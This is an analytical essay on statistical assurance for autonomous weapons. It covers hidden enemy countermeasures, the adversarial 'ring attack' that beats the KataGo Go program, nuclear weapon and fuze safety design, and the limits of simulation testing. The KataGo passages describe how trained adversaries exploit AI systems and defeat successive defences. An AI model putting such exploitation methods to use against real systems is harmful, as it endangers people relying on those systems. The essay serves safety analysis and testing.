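Suppose a missile makes one wrong attack in 10,000 encounters by chance, and a war consists of 10,000 encounters. If nobody exploits the error, the expected number of wrong attacks is one, and there is a 37% chance of none. Now suppose the opponent notices the first wrong attack, works out its cause and reproduces that cause in one encounter in ten. The missile's owner takes 500 encounters to find and repair the fault. The chance of no wrong attacks is still 37%, but the first error now leads to about 50 more, and the expected number rises from one to about 32.

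The errors come in clusters, so a calculation that treats them as independent badly understates how many could occur in the worst wars. Shared software makes the clustering worse, because a trick that works on one missile will usually work on every other missile running the same code. Haugh and colleagues give the example of an illusion of nearby objects that repeatedly triggers a drone's collision-avoidance routine. They suspect that it would work much better against a drone than against a human pilot, who might see through it after a while.

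The missile's owner also learns from the first error. If the owner repaired the fault after 50 encounters instead of 500, only about five more errors would follow the first. Close monitoring of a weapon in use can therefore limit this kind of damage, but it cannot help against a countermeasure that the opponent first uses in a decisive battle.

### Concealment

Armed forces deliberately hold some capabilities back for war or emergencies. The US Department of Defense's dictionary of military terms has long included an entry for wartime reserve modes, also called war reserve modes. It defines them as characteristics and operating procedures of equipment such as sensors, radios, navigation aids, weapons and countermeasures. These modes help a force if opposing commanders do not know about them or misunderstand them, but an opponent who knew about them in advance could exploit or neutralise them.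 According to the definition, forces seldom, if ever, use them before a war or emergency.

A radar might have frequencies that its crew never uses in peacetime, and a jammer might have a program that its crew never runs where foreign aircraft could record it. Such a mode loses much of its value once the other side has seen it, so a commander has good reason to save it for an important battle.

Secrecy also affects how a weapon's owner tests it. If a missile's seeker has a mode reserved for wartime, the owner will be reluctant to use that mode in open-air trials that foreign ships or satellites might observe. The settings a missile uses in a major war may therefore be the ones with the fewest live-fire trials.

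### Two opponents that no test can tell apart

Two possible opponents, A and B, behave identically until war begins. Only B has a hidden countermeasure, which makes the weapon attack the wrong target in a share v of encounters.

Let X be everything the testers can learn before the war, including trial results, observations of foreign exercises and intercepted signals. X has the same probability distribution whether the opponent is A or B, because the two behave identically until the war starts. In trials, the testers play the opponent themselves, using what intelligence services know about its jammers and decoys. The trials therefore leave out B's hidden countermeasure, which the services don't know about.

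A test is a rule for turning X into a decision to pass or fail the weapon. The rule can be as elaborate as the testers like. It may call for more trials after a doubtful result, or even leave part of the decision to a coin toss. But it depends on nothing about the opponent except what is in X, so

P(pass | opponent is B) = P(pass | opponent is A)

If the weapon passes 90% of the time against opponent A, it also passes 90% of the time against opponent B. This equality does not depend on the wartime failure rate v or the number of trials, so running more trials does not help.

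The same reasoning applies to a confidence bound. Let U be an upper bound the testers calculate from X. For U to be a valid 95% bound on the wartime failure rate against B, it must be at least v in at least 95% of test series. But U has the same distribution against A, who is hiding nothing, so it must also be at least v in at least 95% of test series against A. If the testers cannot exclude a countermeasure that works every time, v could be 1, and the only valid bound is 100%.

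In the example of the die in the closed box, an adaptive opponent is like someone who may have a remote control that turns extra faces red, and who will not press the button until the tester has gone home. However many times the tester shakes the box, she will learn nothing about whether the remote control exists.

Singh (2026) proves a general theorem in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*. It implies that if approval is irrevocable and nobody inspects the system afterwards, no change to the test can by itself rule out an adversary that stays dormant until approval.

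Clean trials are no evidence for or against a hidden countermeasure, because they are equally likely whether or not an opponent has one. If planners thought before testing that there was a 10% probability of such a countermeasure, they should still think so after a million clean trials. This argument does not show that any opponent actually has one.

The argument also assumes perfect concealment, but in practice secrets leak. Suppose B's countermeasure has a 30% chance of leaving a trace in X, through a spy or a careless exercise. The pass rates against A and B can then differ by up to 30 percentage points, so a weapon that passes 90% of the time against A might pass only 60% of the time against B. Spending on intelligence could therefore reduce the danger in a way that extra shots at the same simulated opponent could not.

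### Superhuman programs that lose to weak players

The board game Go provides unusually clear evidence that a failure rate depends on the opponent. Go programs have been far stronger than people for years, and researchers can easily play thousands of games against them.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. They trained an adversary program by having it play against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving on to stronger ones. The adversary could make only legal moves. It could run KataGo's neural network on any position and see the output, but it could not see the network's internal workings.

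Their first adversary used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training. It learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and the repaired program won all 1,000 games against the same adversary. By the rule of three, that record bounds its loss rate against this opponent at 0.3%.

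The researchers then trained a new adversary against the repaired program. When the program played without looking ahead, the new adversary won all 1,048 games. The 0.3% bound was still correct, but it applied only to the old adversary.

The new adversary lures KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo plays better with more search steps per move, and at 4,096 steps it is already much stronger than the best human players. At that setting, and without the rule about passing, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the new adversary. At ten million steps, which take more than an hour per move even on a powerful home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games. In most of its losses, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, so the estimate gave no useful warning.

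The adversary loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so no single measure of skill could have predicted the result. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals had trained with it. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the weakness until a deliberate search found it.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions that contained such rings. This worked well against the original attack, but Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further and it began to win again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One was nine rounds of training in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. The other was a strong program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case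 the original type was causing the weakness.

| Program | Opponent | Search steps per move | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | Original ring attack | 32 | 0 of 50 games |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | Retrained attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained attack | 65,536 | 27% |
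| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds of defence | Final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI. All the attacks in the table are variants of the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues also found a different attack that makes KataGo needlessly give away two stones. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 search steps but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

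The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, for example, a newly trained attacker won 81% of games when the program took 512 search steps per move, but only 4% at 4,096 steps. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack is easy, but that none of their defences withstood an attacker that could adapt. Likewise, passing its trials shows only that a weapon can cope with the fixed set of tricks used in them.

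KataGo remains extremely strong. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 after months of study and with a two-stone head start. He had said beforehand that winning an even game was currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. By contrast, a Go expert on Wang's team learned the ring attack from the adversary's games and used it to beat an earlier version of KataGo that had a nine-stone head start. Shin won the deciding game by patiently securing territory, so his match does not show whether the newest versions still have the weakness. The newest version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024.

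These win rates do not apply to weapons. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from training a program against copies of itself, which is not how engineers normally train a missile to recognise ships. In other ways, a Go program should be easier to defend than a weapon, because the rules limit the possible moves, every move is visible, and the program is already far better than people at ordinary play.

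### Misses and wrong attacks

A Go program that loses a game has failed at its task, as a weapon does when it misses and hits an empty field. A catastrophic engagement error is a different kind of failure, in which the weapon attacks the wrong thing, and an opponent who can make a weapon miss cannot necessarily cause one.

Many countermeasures only cause misses. Smoke hides a tank from a camera, jamming prevents a shell from determining its position, and a missile may not attack a warship that looks like a ferry. These countermeasures protect the opponent's forces and need not endanger anyone else.

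Other countermeasures turn the weapon on the wrong target. A radar-hunting weapon like Harpy might attack an imitation military radar placed on a hospital roof. A warship could sail so close to a ferry that a missile hits the ferry instead. False position signals could lead a loitering munition out of the area its commander had set, and jamming its radio link could block a recall order.

Opponents usually have a stronger motive to cause misses than catastrophic errors, because each miss can save something of their own. Tricking a missile into sinking a neutral country's ferry might turn that country against the missile's owner, or against the opponent if investigators discovered the trick. Using civilians as shields is also a war crime. The fall in Excalibur's hit rate is therefore strong evidence that jamming can ruin a weapon's accuracy, but much weaker evidence about catastrophic errors.

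An opponent can also cause catastrophic errors without meaning to. Suppose an opponent uses decoys to protect a warship, and they divert 60 of every 100 missiles fired at it. If one in 20 of the diverted missiles flies on, searches again and attacks a merchant ship, the decoys lead to three wrong attacks per 100 shots.

Designers can sometimes make a weapon miss instead of attacking the wrong target. For example, a missile that destroys itself whenever it loses track of its target will sink fewer ferries. But an opponent can then defeat the missile by making it lose track. Haugh and colleagues list resistance to attacks that deliberately trigger fail-safes as a problem that still needs research. A government that worries mainly about neutral shipping may accept more misses to get fewer wrong attacks, but its commanders may be less willing to if the missile stops working in the first week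 of a war.

### Bounds for a stated list of opponents

A fair objection to the argument about opponents A and B is that, by the same reasoning, nobody could ever certify a lock, because a burglar might have a secret key that opens every door. Real opponents are limited by the laws of physics and by their money and knowledge.

A bound can be valid even if it applies only to a stated set of opponents. Suppose testers list 20 countermeasures and run 2,995 trials against each, all without an error. They can then claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than one in 1,000 against any countermeasure on the list. They don't need to correct for having run 20 tests, because if the error rate against the worst countermeasure were above one in 1,000, the trials against it would have had less than a 5% chance of being error-free. The claim also covers an opponent who switches between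 the listed countermeasures from one encounter to the next, since the average error rate across them cannot exceed the highest.

The claim requires 59,900 trials and does not cover combinations of countermeasures. Twenty countermeasures form 190 pairs, and testing every pair as well would bring the total to about 629,000 trials. The trials must also use each countermeasure as skilfully as the opponent would, with the best timing and placement.

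Physics sets the firmest limits on an opponent. The power that reaches a missile from a jammer falls with the square of the distance, so a jammer ten kilometres away delivers a hundredth of the power it would from one kilometre. Engineers can therefore calculate how close a jammer of a given strength must come to blind a seeker, but only for the kinds of jamming they have thought of.

The need for computing power did little to limit attackers in the Go experiments. Training the original ring attack took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Training the attacker that won 81% of games after the nine rounds of defence took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it played against.

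An opponent's lack of knowledge about the weapon is a better protection. The adversary had a copy of KataGo to practise on, but an army will rarely have an intact enemy missile and its software. When Wang and colleagues tried the ring attack on two other strong programs that the adversary had not practised against, it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games. But the expert on their team, who had learned the attack by reading game records, beat one of those two programs without a computer's help. A weapon's secrets are also hard to keep in a long war, because some missiles fail to explode and the other side collects them.

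None of these limits shows that a list of countermeasures is complete. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine-learning models, describes a long cycle in which researchers defended models against known attacks and others then found new ones. When researchers trained models on examples of simple attacks, attackers developed attacks that worked in several steps. Researchers countered those with a technique called defensive distillation, which attackers later defeated too. Each defence addressed particular attacks, and an attacker needed only one route that nobody had defended.

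Trials against the listed countermeasures cannot reveal one that is missing from the list, for the same reason that they cannot distinguish A from B. Suppose the planners think there is a 10% probability that the opponent has an unlisted countermeasure that would cause a wrong attack in half of all encounters. If the true rate is otherwise one in 1,000, the expected rate of wrong attacks in war is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the planners' guess about what is missing from the list. Even if doubling the number of trials let the testers halve the rate for listed countermeasures, the expected rate would fall only to about 5.0%.

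## How are other weapons certified to failure rates too low to test?

Armed forces already accept claims about rare failures that no series of trials could prove. In a letter of March 1968, Carl Walske, an American defence official, set two limits on the probability of accidental nuclear detonation, now called the Walske criteria (quoted in Wolfgang, 2012, *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*). In normal storage and use, the probability must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a plane crash, it must not exceed one in a million per accident. Both limits apply before the weapon receives the signal that starts to prepare it for firing.

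Walske also had to decide what the probability should cover. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* reports that officials in the 1960s quoted probabilities without making clear whether they meant one weapon or all of them, or one year or a weapon's lifetime. Some officials assumed that an accident had happened, while others included the chance of one.

The United States has had 32 nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused a nuclear detonation. Even if all 32 counted as trials, the 95% upper bound on the chance of detonation would be 8.9% per accident, tens of thousands of times the permitted rate. Many do not count, because crews kept the nuclear core of early weapons separate until shortly before use. Donnell (2011) writes in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that "it is impossible to test-in safety". Realistic accident tests destroy expensive hardware, some need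 facilities that do not exist, and no number of tests could cover every possible accident.

### Locks, barriers and a part that melts

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. One had four safety devices, and the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of them. The fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented a detonation. A bomb that falls by accident goes through much the same conditions as one dropped deliberately.

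Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, later developed a design approach based on four principles.

Isolation means keeping stray energy away from the parts that could start a detonation. Engineers enclose the detonators and their firing circuits in a metal barrier that electricity cannot easily cross.

The barrier must admit the genuine arming signal, so the designers also rely on incompatibility, the principle that nothing in an accident should resemble that signal. A mechanical switch called a "strong link" lets energy through only after it receives a complex pattern. The weapon does not store the pattern, and a wrong pattern locks the switch permanently. Many older switches turned when 28 volts from the aircraft reached a small motor, so a loose wire could arm them.

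A hot enough fire will eventually ruin any barrier or switch, so the third principle, inoperability, requires the weapon to stop working before that happens. This is the job of a "weak link", a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate. It often contains a material that melts well before the barrier or strong links fail. Wolfgang compares the weak link to an ice cream bar and the strong link to a steel lock in the same fire.

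Independence means that no single cause should defeat several protections. Sandia's designs normally have three safety subsystems, and the engineers credit each with a failure rate of at most one in a thousand. Multiplying the three rates gives one in a billion for normal conditions. In an accident, the engineers count on only two subsystems, which gives one in a million.

Even the rate for one subsystem is hard to test. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, calculates that about 700 tests without a failure would give only 50% confidence in one subsystem under one set of conditions, and that 95% confidence would take 2,995. Brewer states that a standard test program cannot prove that a weapon meets the Walske criteria. Designers "assert" that it does, based on physics, limited testing, quality control and expert judgement. A separate Sandia department,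 with its own funding and managers, then looks for weaknesses in the assertion.

Unlike a confidence bound, a figure of one in a million from this process depends on an argument about why the parts would fail safely and separately. A mistake in that argument could make the figure wrong by any amount. But the argument can draw on melting points and electrical properties that engineers have measured thoroughly and that will be the same in the next accident.

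### Fuzes

A similar practice applies to ordinary missiles and shells. A fuze detonates the warhead at the right moment, and its safety device keeps it from doing so earlier. In a common design, a metal barrier separates a small, sensitive detonator from the main explosive. If the detonator goes off by accident, the barrier blocks the shock.

The American fuze standard, *MIL-STD-1316E*, allows no more than one safety failure in a million fuzes before the intended arming sequence begins. Engineers must calculate the rate and verify it by test and analysis "to the extent practical". *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024), a US Army briefing, gives the same limit and cites the newer revision F.

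*Safety and Arming Device Design Principles* (Fowler, 1999) explains that US Navy engineers met this requirement by using at least two locks that responded to different physical conditions. In one missile fuze, an electrical launch signal releases the first lock, and air pressure from the missile's speed releases the second. If each lock fails once in a thousand times and the failures are independent, the two fail together once in a million. Fowler notes that a failure rate of one in a thousand is much easier to demonstrate.

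Between 1957 and 1999, more than 175,000 of the Navy's Mark Series safety devices entered service without a safety failure. If each device counts as one trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 58,000. That is still 17 times the permitted rate, so the service record alone could not confirm that the devices met the requirement.

The standard permits a higher failure rate as the weapon gets farther from its crew. For a shell, it allows one premature arming in 10,000 before the shell leaves the barrel, and one in 1,000 between the barrel and a safe distance from the gun. Beyond that distance the fuze is supposed to arm, so the limits no longer apply. They don't cover an autonomous weapon that attacks a ferry by mistake, because the error happens after this point and the fuze may have worked perfectly.

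### When two locks fail together

Suppose that two locks each fail once in a thousand times, but that a shared cause, such as a fire or a wiring fault, defeats both in one case in 10,000. The probability that both fail is then

0.0001 + (0.0009 × 0.0009) ≈ 0.000101

This is about one in 9,900, or 101 times the one in a million that the multiplication gave. The shared cause accounts for nearly all of it. Adding a third lock with the same weakness would reduce the total only to about one in 10,000.

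Testing each lock separately would not reveal the problem, because each would still fail one time in a thousand. For the same reason, Butler and Finelli objected to multiplying the failure rates of separate computer programs.

Fowler gives two examples of safeguards that look independent but can fail from the same cause. Two mechanical locks may depend on the same housing, so a crack in the housing can release both. An electronic fuze may require one voltage to show that launch has begun and another to show that the missile has manoeuvred, but a stray 28-volt signal could imitate both.

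Designers reduce the danger by making the protections physically different. Brewer suggests using different materials, energy types, locations and design teams, and asking a separate team to search for connections between the protections. These measures give engineers reason to believe the failures are independent, although engineers cannot measure the probability of a connection nobody has found.

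### Duds that the tests did not predict

A safety feature can also perform much worse in war than its specification requires. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs, called submunitions, over a wide area, and any that do not explode on landing can kill people later. At least 25 American troops died from their own side's submunitions during the 1991 Gulf War, according to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993).

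The US Army wanted no more than 5% of its submunitions to be duds. In tests of sample rounds from each batch, its artillery submunitions had average dud rates of 2% to 3.3%. Its MLRS rocket submunitions had rates of 2% to 23%, so a full launcher load could leave between 154 and 1,777 duds. The 23% came from rockets chilled to −25°F. The Army did not test the artillery batches in extreme temperatures. It also did not record how many submunitions failed in the war. A clearance company, CMS, later found 117,845 of these duds in one of seven sectors in Kuwait, but the dud rate there can't be calculated without knowing how many were fired.

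The figures for scatterable mines allow a rough comparison. Shells and cluster bombs can spread these mines as they do submunitions, and each mine is supposed to destroy itself after a set time. A 2002 GAO report compared the Pentagon's claims with CMS's count.

| Evidence | Result | Share of mines that failed to destroy themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Proving-ground tests | None left live out of almost 67,000 | Below 0.0045%, by the rule of three |
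| Pentagon's claimed rate | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Clearance of one sector in Kuwait | 1,977 duds, with about 118,000 mines used in the whole war | At least 1.7%, if both counts are right |

At the claimed rate, the whole war would have produced about 12 duds. CMS reported 165 times as many in a single sector, which gives a dud rate about 370 times the upper bound from the proving-ground tests.

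The Department of Defense replied that GAO's draft contained factual inaccuracies and speculation. CMS's figures do have a serious inconsistency, since CMS reported 746 duds of an anti-tank type called RAAM, although the Pentagon said it had fired only 432 of them. Without the RAAM mines, there would still be 1,231 duds, or about 1% of the mines used. Some Pentagon experts suggested that American forces had used many thousands more mines than they reported. But at the claimed dud rate, they would have had to use nearly 20 million mines to leave 1,977 duds. Other Army documents contradict the claim. A study from 2000 put RAAM's dud rate at over 7% or over 10%, depending on the fuze.

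A self-destructing mine relies on an active safety feature, because its clock, battery and explosive must all work after a rough landing. If any of them fails, the mine may stay dangerous. A barrier in a fuze is passive, because it is already in place when something goes wrong, and many faults leave it there. Brewer prefers passive features for this reason, and the makers of autonomous weapons should too, where they can.

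### What carries over to target recognition

To certify a fuze or a nuclear weapon, engineers divide it into parts, estimate how often each part fails and combine the estimates. Brewer requires them to identify the critical parameters of each safety feature, such as a melting temperature, and show that the finished part meets them.

A trained neural network has no such parts. Its decision about whether a vessel is a warship depends on a very large number of values learned from examples. No single value has a failure rate, and engineers cannot conclude from inspecting one that the network will never mistake a ferry for a warship.

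Using two networks that must agree does not solve the problem. If each network errs once in a thousand times, and their errors have the correlation of about 0.6 that Gottschalk and colleagues found, the probability that both err is

0.001² + 0.6 × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.0006

This is 600 times the figure for independent networks. The second network would be right in only about 40% of the cases where the first was wrong.

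According to Fowler, the fuze standard normally excludes the target-detecting function. He also advises against letting a missile's guidance computer generate the signals that arm the warhead. The computer would then have to meet the one-in-a-million requirement itself, which he calls "cost prohibitive" in most cases.

Redington describes a more promising method. Engineers who cannot analyse a fuze's complicated software may assume that the software fails every time. The fuze can still pass if a simple mechanism with a low failure rate blocks the dangerous result. For an autonomous weapon, engineers would assume that the recognition software will attack anything it can, then work out how much harm the rest of the weapon would allow.

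### Limits that do not depend on recognition

Designers can put simple outer limits on what a weapon is able to attack. If these limits are separate from the recognition software, engineers can certify them much as they certify a fuze.

| Limit | A simple way to enforce it | What it costs in use |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A separate navigation unit disarms the warhead outside a set boundary | Targets can escape by crossing the boundary |
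| Time | A timer disarms the weapon, or its battery runs out | An opponent can wait until the weapon expires |
| Number of shots | The weapon carries one warhead or a small magazine | Destroying several targets takes more weapons |
| Target class | The weapon cannot fire unless a measurement, such as speed, passes a threshold | The weapon ignores genuine targets on the wrong side of the threshold |
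| Physical arming conditions | Locks release only after launch and a set distance | The weapon cannot attack anything very close |

A limit on target class is simple only if it uses a direct measurement. For example, the rule "attack only objects flying towards the ship at more than 200 metres per second" excludes every ferry. The rule "attack only warships" isn't simple, because it depends on the recognition software whose errors it is supposed to guard against.

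Limits on area and time can be especially useful together. Suppose a missile can attack only inside a marked patch of sea and disarms itself after 30 minutes. A ferry travelling at 20 knots covers about 19 kilometres in that time. If planners survey the sea before launch and find no ferries in the patch or within 19 kilometres of it, none travelling at that speed can enter while the missile is armed. The ferries are safe even if the recognition software classifies everything it detects as a target, provided that the survey missed nothing and both limits work.

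If the boundary fails on one flight in a million, a campaign of 5,000 flights has about a 0.5% chance of at least one failure. That figure covers only accidental faults, and the Walske criteria and the fuze standard likewise address malfunctions and accidents, not an enemy who studies the mechanism. An enemy who transmits false satellite-navigation signals might cause the missile to calculate that it is still inside its boundary when it is not. An internal clock would be harder to interfere with, and no interference could enable a missile with one warhead to attack a second time.

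Inside the limits, the weapon is as likely as before to mistake any given ferry for a warship. The armed drone in the earlier example makes an average of two wrong attacks in 5,000 two-hour flights. Cutting each flight to 30 minutes reduces the average to 0.5, but it also cuts search time by three-quarters. If commanders order 20,000 short flights to search as much as before, they should again expect two wrong attacks.

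Limits do more to contain a flaw that affects a whole fleet at once. For the fleet of 1,000 drones with a shared flaw, suppose only 20 could be armed on any day, each with one warhead. The worst case would fall from 1,000 wrong attacks to 20, as long as separate hardware enforced the limit.

### What the limits cost

Every extra safety feature can stop a weapon from working when its owner needs it. American nuclear engineers call this the "Always/Never" problem, because a nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never otherwise. Weaver recounts that when Sandia's engineers wanted an extra safety switch on missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that the switch would make the warheads less reliable. As late as 1990, only half of the American nuclear stockpile had the newer safety design.

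If four separate limits on an autonomous missile each wrongly blocked 2% of legitimate attacks, together they would block about 8% (1 − 0.98⁴). At the US Navy's price for an LRASM, that would waste about $40 million worth of missiles in every hundred fired.

A tight boundary can reduce a weapon's effectiveness much more than this when the target is moving. A warship travelling at 30 knots can be anywhere within about 28 kilometres of its last known position after half an hour, an area of about 2,400 square kilometres. If the missile may search only within ten kilometres of that position, and the ship is equally likely to be anywhere in the larger circle, there is a 13% chance that the ship is inside the search area. Expanding the boundary to cover the whole circle restores the chance of finding the warship, but may bring ferries and fishing boats inside.

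Opponents can also exploit a limit once they learn it. A radar crew that knows a loitering munition expires after 30 minutes can switch off its radar for that long, although the munition will still have suppressed the radar during that time. Letting commanders extend the time by radio requires a link that the opponent may jam.

Strict limits hamper a gun such as Phalanx relatively little, because it defends a small area around one ship against fast objects flying towards it. They most hamper a missile that must search a crowded strait for a moving ship, which is the case where commanders would most like to rely on its recognition software.

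## Can simulation replace missing live-fire trials?

Testers can simulate sending a missile into a strait full of ferries thousands of times without endangering anyone, which they can't do on any test range. Some simulations model everything in software, including the missile. In a hardware-in-the-loop simulation, the missile's real computer receives artificial signals, so testers have to model the scene but not the recognition software. In other simulations, crews use real controls against computer-generated opponents.

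The US military already relies on simulation where live tests fall short. *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), a US Department of Defense (DoD) manual, gives several reasons for using it. Testers may have no real example of an enemy weapon or too few friendly forces, or the situation may be too large or dangerous to stage.

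### Finding faults and comparing designs

Simulation is good at finding faults. Suppose a simulated missile attacks a ferry in fog when the sun is low. Engineers can replay the run, change one condition at a time and learn what triggers the error. They can then stage the same scene on a range with an empty hull. If the real missile attacks the hull, they have confirmed the fault with one shot instead of thousands. If it doesn't, the shot has found no fault, but it is evidence that the simulation is inaccurate under those conditions.

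A simulation can also rank designs correctly while getting their failure rates wrong. If the simulated fog is too thin, two missiles might make 20 and 40 wrong attacks per million simulated encounters when the true figures are 40 and 80, but the first is still the better missile. The ranking can be wrong if the flaw favours one design, as thin fog would favour a missile that relies on a camera over one that relies on radar.

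For both purposes, the simulation only has to be roughly right, and a live test can check the result. The simulation must be much more accurate to bound a very low failure rate.

### Estimating a rare error in fewer runs

Suppose a missile makes a catastrophic engagement error once in a million simulated encounters, and testers want to measure that rate. In 100 million random runs, they would expect 100 errors, but the actual count would typically differ by about ten (the square root of 100), or 10%. To be 95% confident that their estimate was within 10% of the simulated rate, they would need about 384 million runs.

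At a tenth of a second per run, 100 million runs would take one computer 116 days and a thousand computers less than three hours. Detailed simulations are often far slower, so testers look for ways to get the same precision from fewer runs.

The standard method is importance sampling, which Uesato and colleagues used: testers draw dangerous situations too often and reweight the results. As before, f(s) is the share of encounters in the operational profile that involve situation s. If g(s) is the share of simulated runs that involve it, the estimated failure rate after n runs is

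p̂ = (1/n) × Σ w(sᵢ) × cᵢ, with w(s) = f(s)/g(s)

Here sᵢ is the situation in run i, and cᵢ is 1 if the missile errs in that run and 0 otherwise. A situation that testers draw a thousand times too often gets a weight of one thousandth, so on average the estimate equals the missile's true error rate in the simulation.

For example, suppose that one encounter in 10,000 takes place in dense fog, and that the missile errs in 1% of those and never elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is one in a million. The testers make 20,000 runs and put half of them in fog. Each foggy run has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The 10,000 foggy runs produce about 100 errors, so the estimate is

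(100 × 0.0002)/20,000 = 0.000001

This is the right answer, and it is as precise as the one from 100 million random runs, with 5,000 times fewer runs.

Much larger reductions in the number of simulated runs are possible. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng and colleagues reported testing automated vehicles 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary simulated driving. They trained the surrounding cars to make dangerous manoeuvres at the moments that mattered most, then reweighted the results. This method reduces the runs needed to learn how a vehicle performs in a given model of traffic, but it doesn't make the model more accurate.

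### When the sampling misses a danger

The estimate is correct on average only if g(s) is above zero for every situation that can occur in use and cause an error. A situation that testers never draw contributes nothing to the estimate, however dangerous it is.

Suppose one encounter in 20,000 involves a ferry with an unusual radar, and the missile always attacks it. The true failure rate is then about 51 in a million. If the testers leave such ferries out of the simulation, they will still estimate one in a million, with a calculated margin of error of about 10%.

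Including the ferries often doesn't correct the estimate. If the testers don't know that these ferries are dangerous, they will draw them along with other fair-weather traffic, in about one run in 40,000. Each of those runs has a weight of 2. There is a 61% chance that no such ferry appears in 20,000 runs, which again gives an estimate of one in a million. If exactly one appears, the estimate jumps to about 101 in a million. The method is right on average, but most test series would give an answer 51 times too low, with no sign that anything was wrong.

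Uesato and colleagues worked out that the most efficient way to choose the runs is to draw each situation in proportion to its frequency in use multiplied by the square root of the probability that the system fails in it. Nobody knows those failure probabilities in advance, so they used predictions. If the predictions are poor, testers need more runs, but the estimated failure rate is still correct on average as long as no predicted probability gets too close to zero.

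In the fog example, testers who were sure that the missile erred only in fog would follow this rule by setting every run in fog. They would need only 10,000 runs, half as many as before, but they would never find the ferries. A cautious tester therefore uses some runs for situations that look safe, even though estimating the known danger with the same precision then takes more runs in total.

### Why a billion runs are not enough

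All of this concerns the failure rate inside the simulation. To connect it to the real one, imagine that testers draw situations at random from the operational profile and run each of them twice, once on a range and once in the simulation. If the real missile errs, either the simulated missile errs too or the two results disagree. It follows that

p(real) ≤ p(simulated) + d

where d is the probability that simulation and reality disagree about whether the missile errs.

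The real failure rate is at most the failure rate in simulation plus d, the probability that a live trial would turn out differently from its simulation. A billion simulated runs without an error bound the failure rate in simulation at about three in a billion. Testers can measure d only by comparing the simulation with real trials. If 60 matched live trials show no disagreement, the 95% bound on d is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.9%. The bound on the real failure rate is therefore also about 4.9%, and more simulated runs would not noticeably lower it.

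| Matched live trials, no disagreement | 1,000 clean simulated runs | 1 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.31% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

After the first million simulated runs, further runs make almost no difference. Testers still need about 30,000 live trials to support a claim of at most one error in 10,000, and they had hoped simulation would let them avoid those trials. Sixty live trials without an error bound the failure rate at 4.9% without any simulation, so on this reasoning the billion simulated runs have not improved the bound.

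In its manual, DoD also distinguishes random uncertainty, which shrinks as testers collect more samples, from a constant error in a model, which is "independent of the number of samples".

Agreement on clean trials is also weak evidence that a simulation can predict errors. A program that always reported "no error" would match 60 clean live trials. A stricter check would stage the situations in which the simulated missile errs and see whether the real one errs too. This would expose the program that always reports "no error", because it never predicts an error. But it can't reveal the harmful disagreements, in which the simulated missile is safe and the real one is not.

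If testers use a live trial to adjust the simulation, they also lose that trial as independent evidence of its accuracy. Engineers could tune a model until it reproduced all 60 results, but the match would mainly show that they had tuned it well. The manual forbids validating a model with the data that engineers used to build, fit or train it.

### Arguments that could lower the limit

Testers can get a bound below 4.9% if they have good reasons to believe the simulation is accurate where they haven't checked it. Suppose engineers can show that simulation and reality could disagree only in dense fog, which makes up 1% of the operational profile. They run all 60 matched trials in dense fog and find no disagreement. The bound on d over the whole profile is then 1% of 4.9%, or about one in 2,000. As in the earlier example of trials in storms, the improvement depends on the claim about the untested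 conditions, here that the simulation matches reality outside dense fog.

Physics sometimes provides such an argument. The strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the distance cuts the echo to a sixteenth. Engineers who have measured the echo at five kilometres can calculate it at ten with some confidence. The manual allows testers to use physical laws this way to extend live results to untested conditions, if they understand the model's limitations and quantify the remaining uncertainty.

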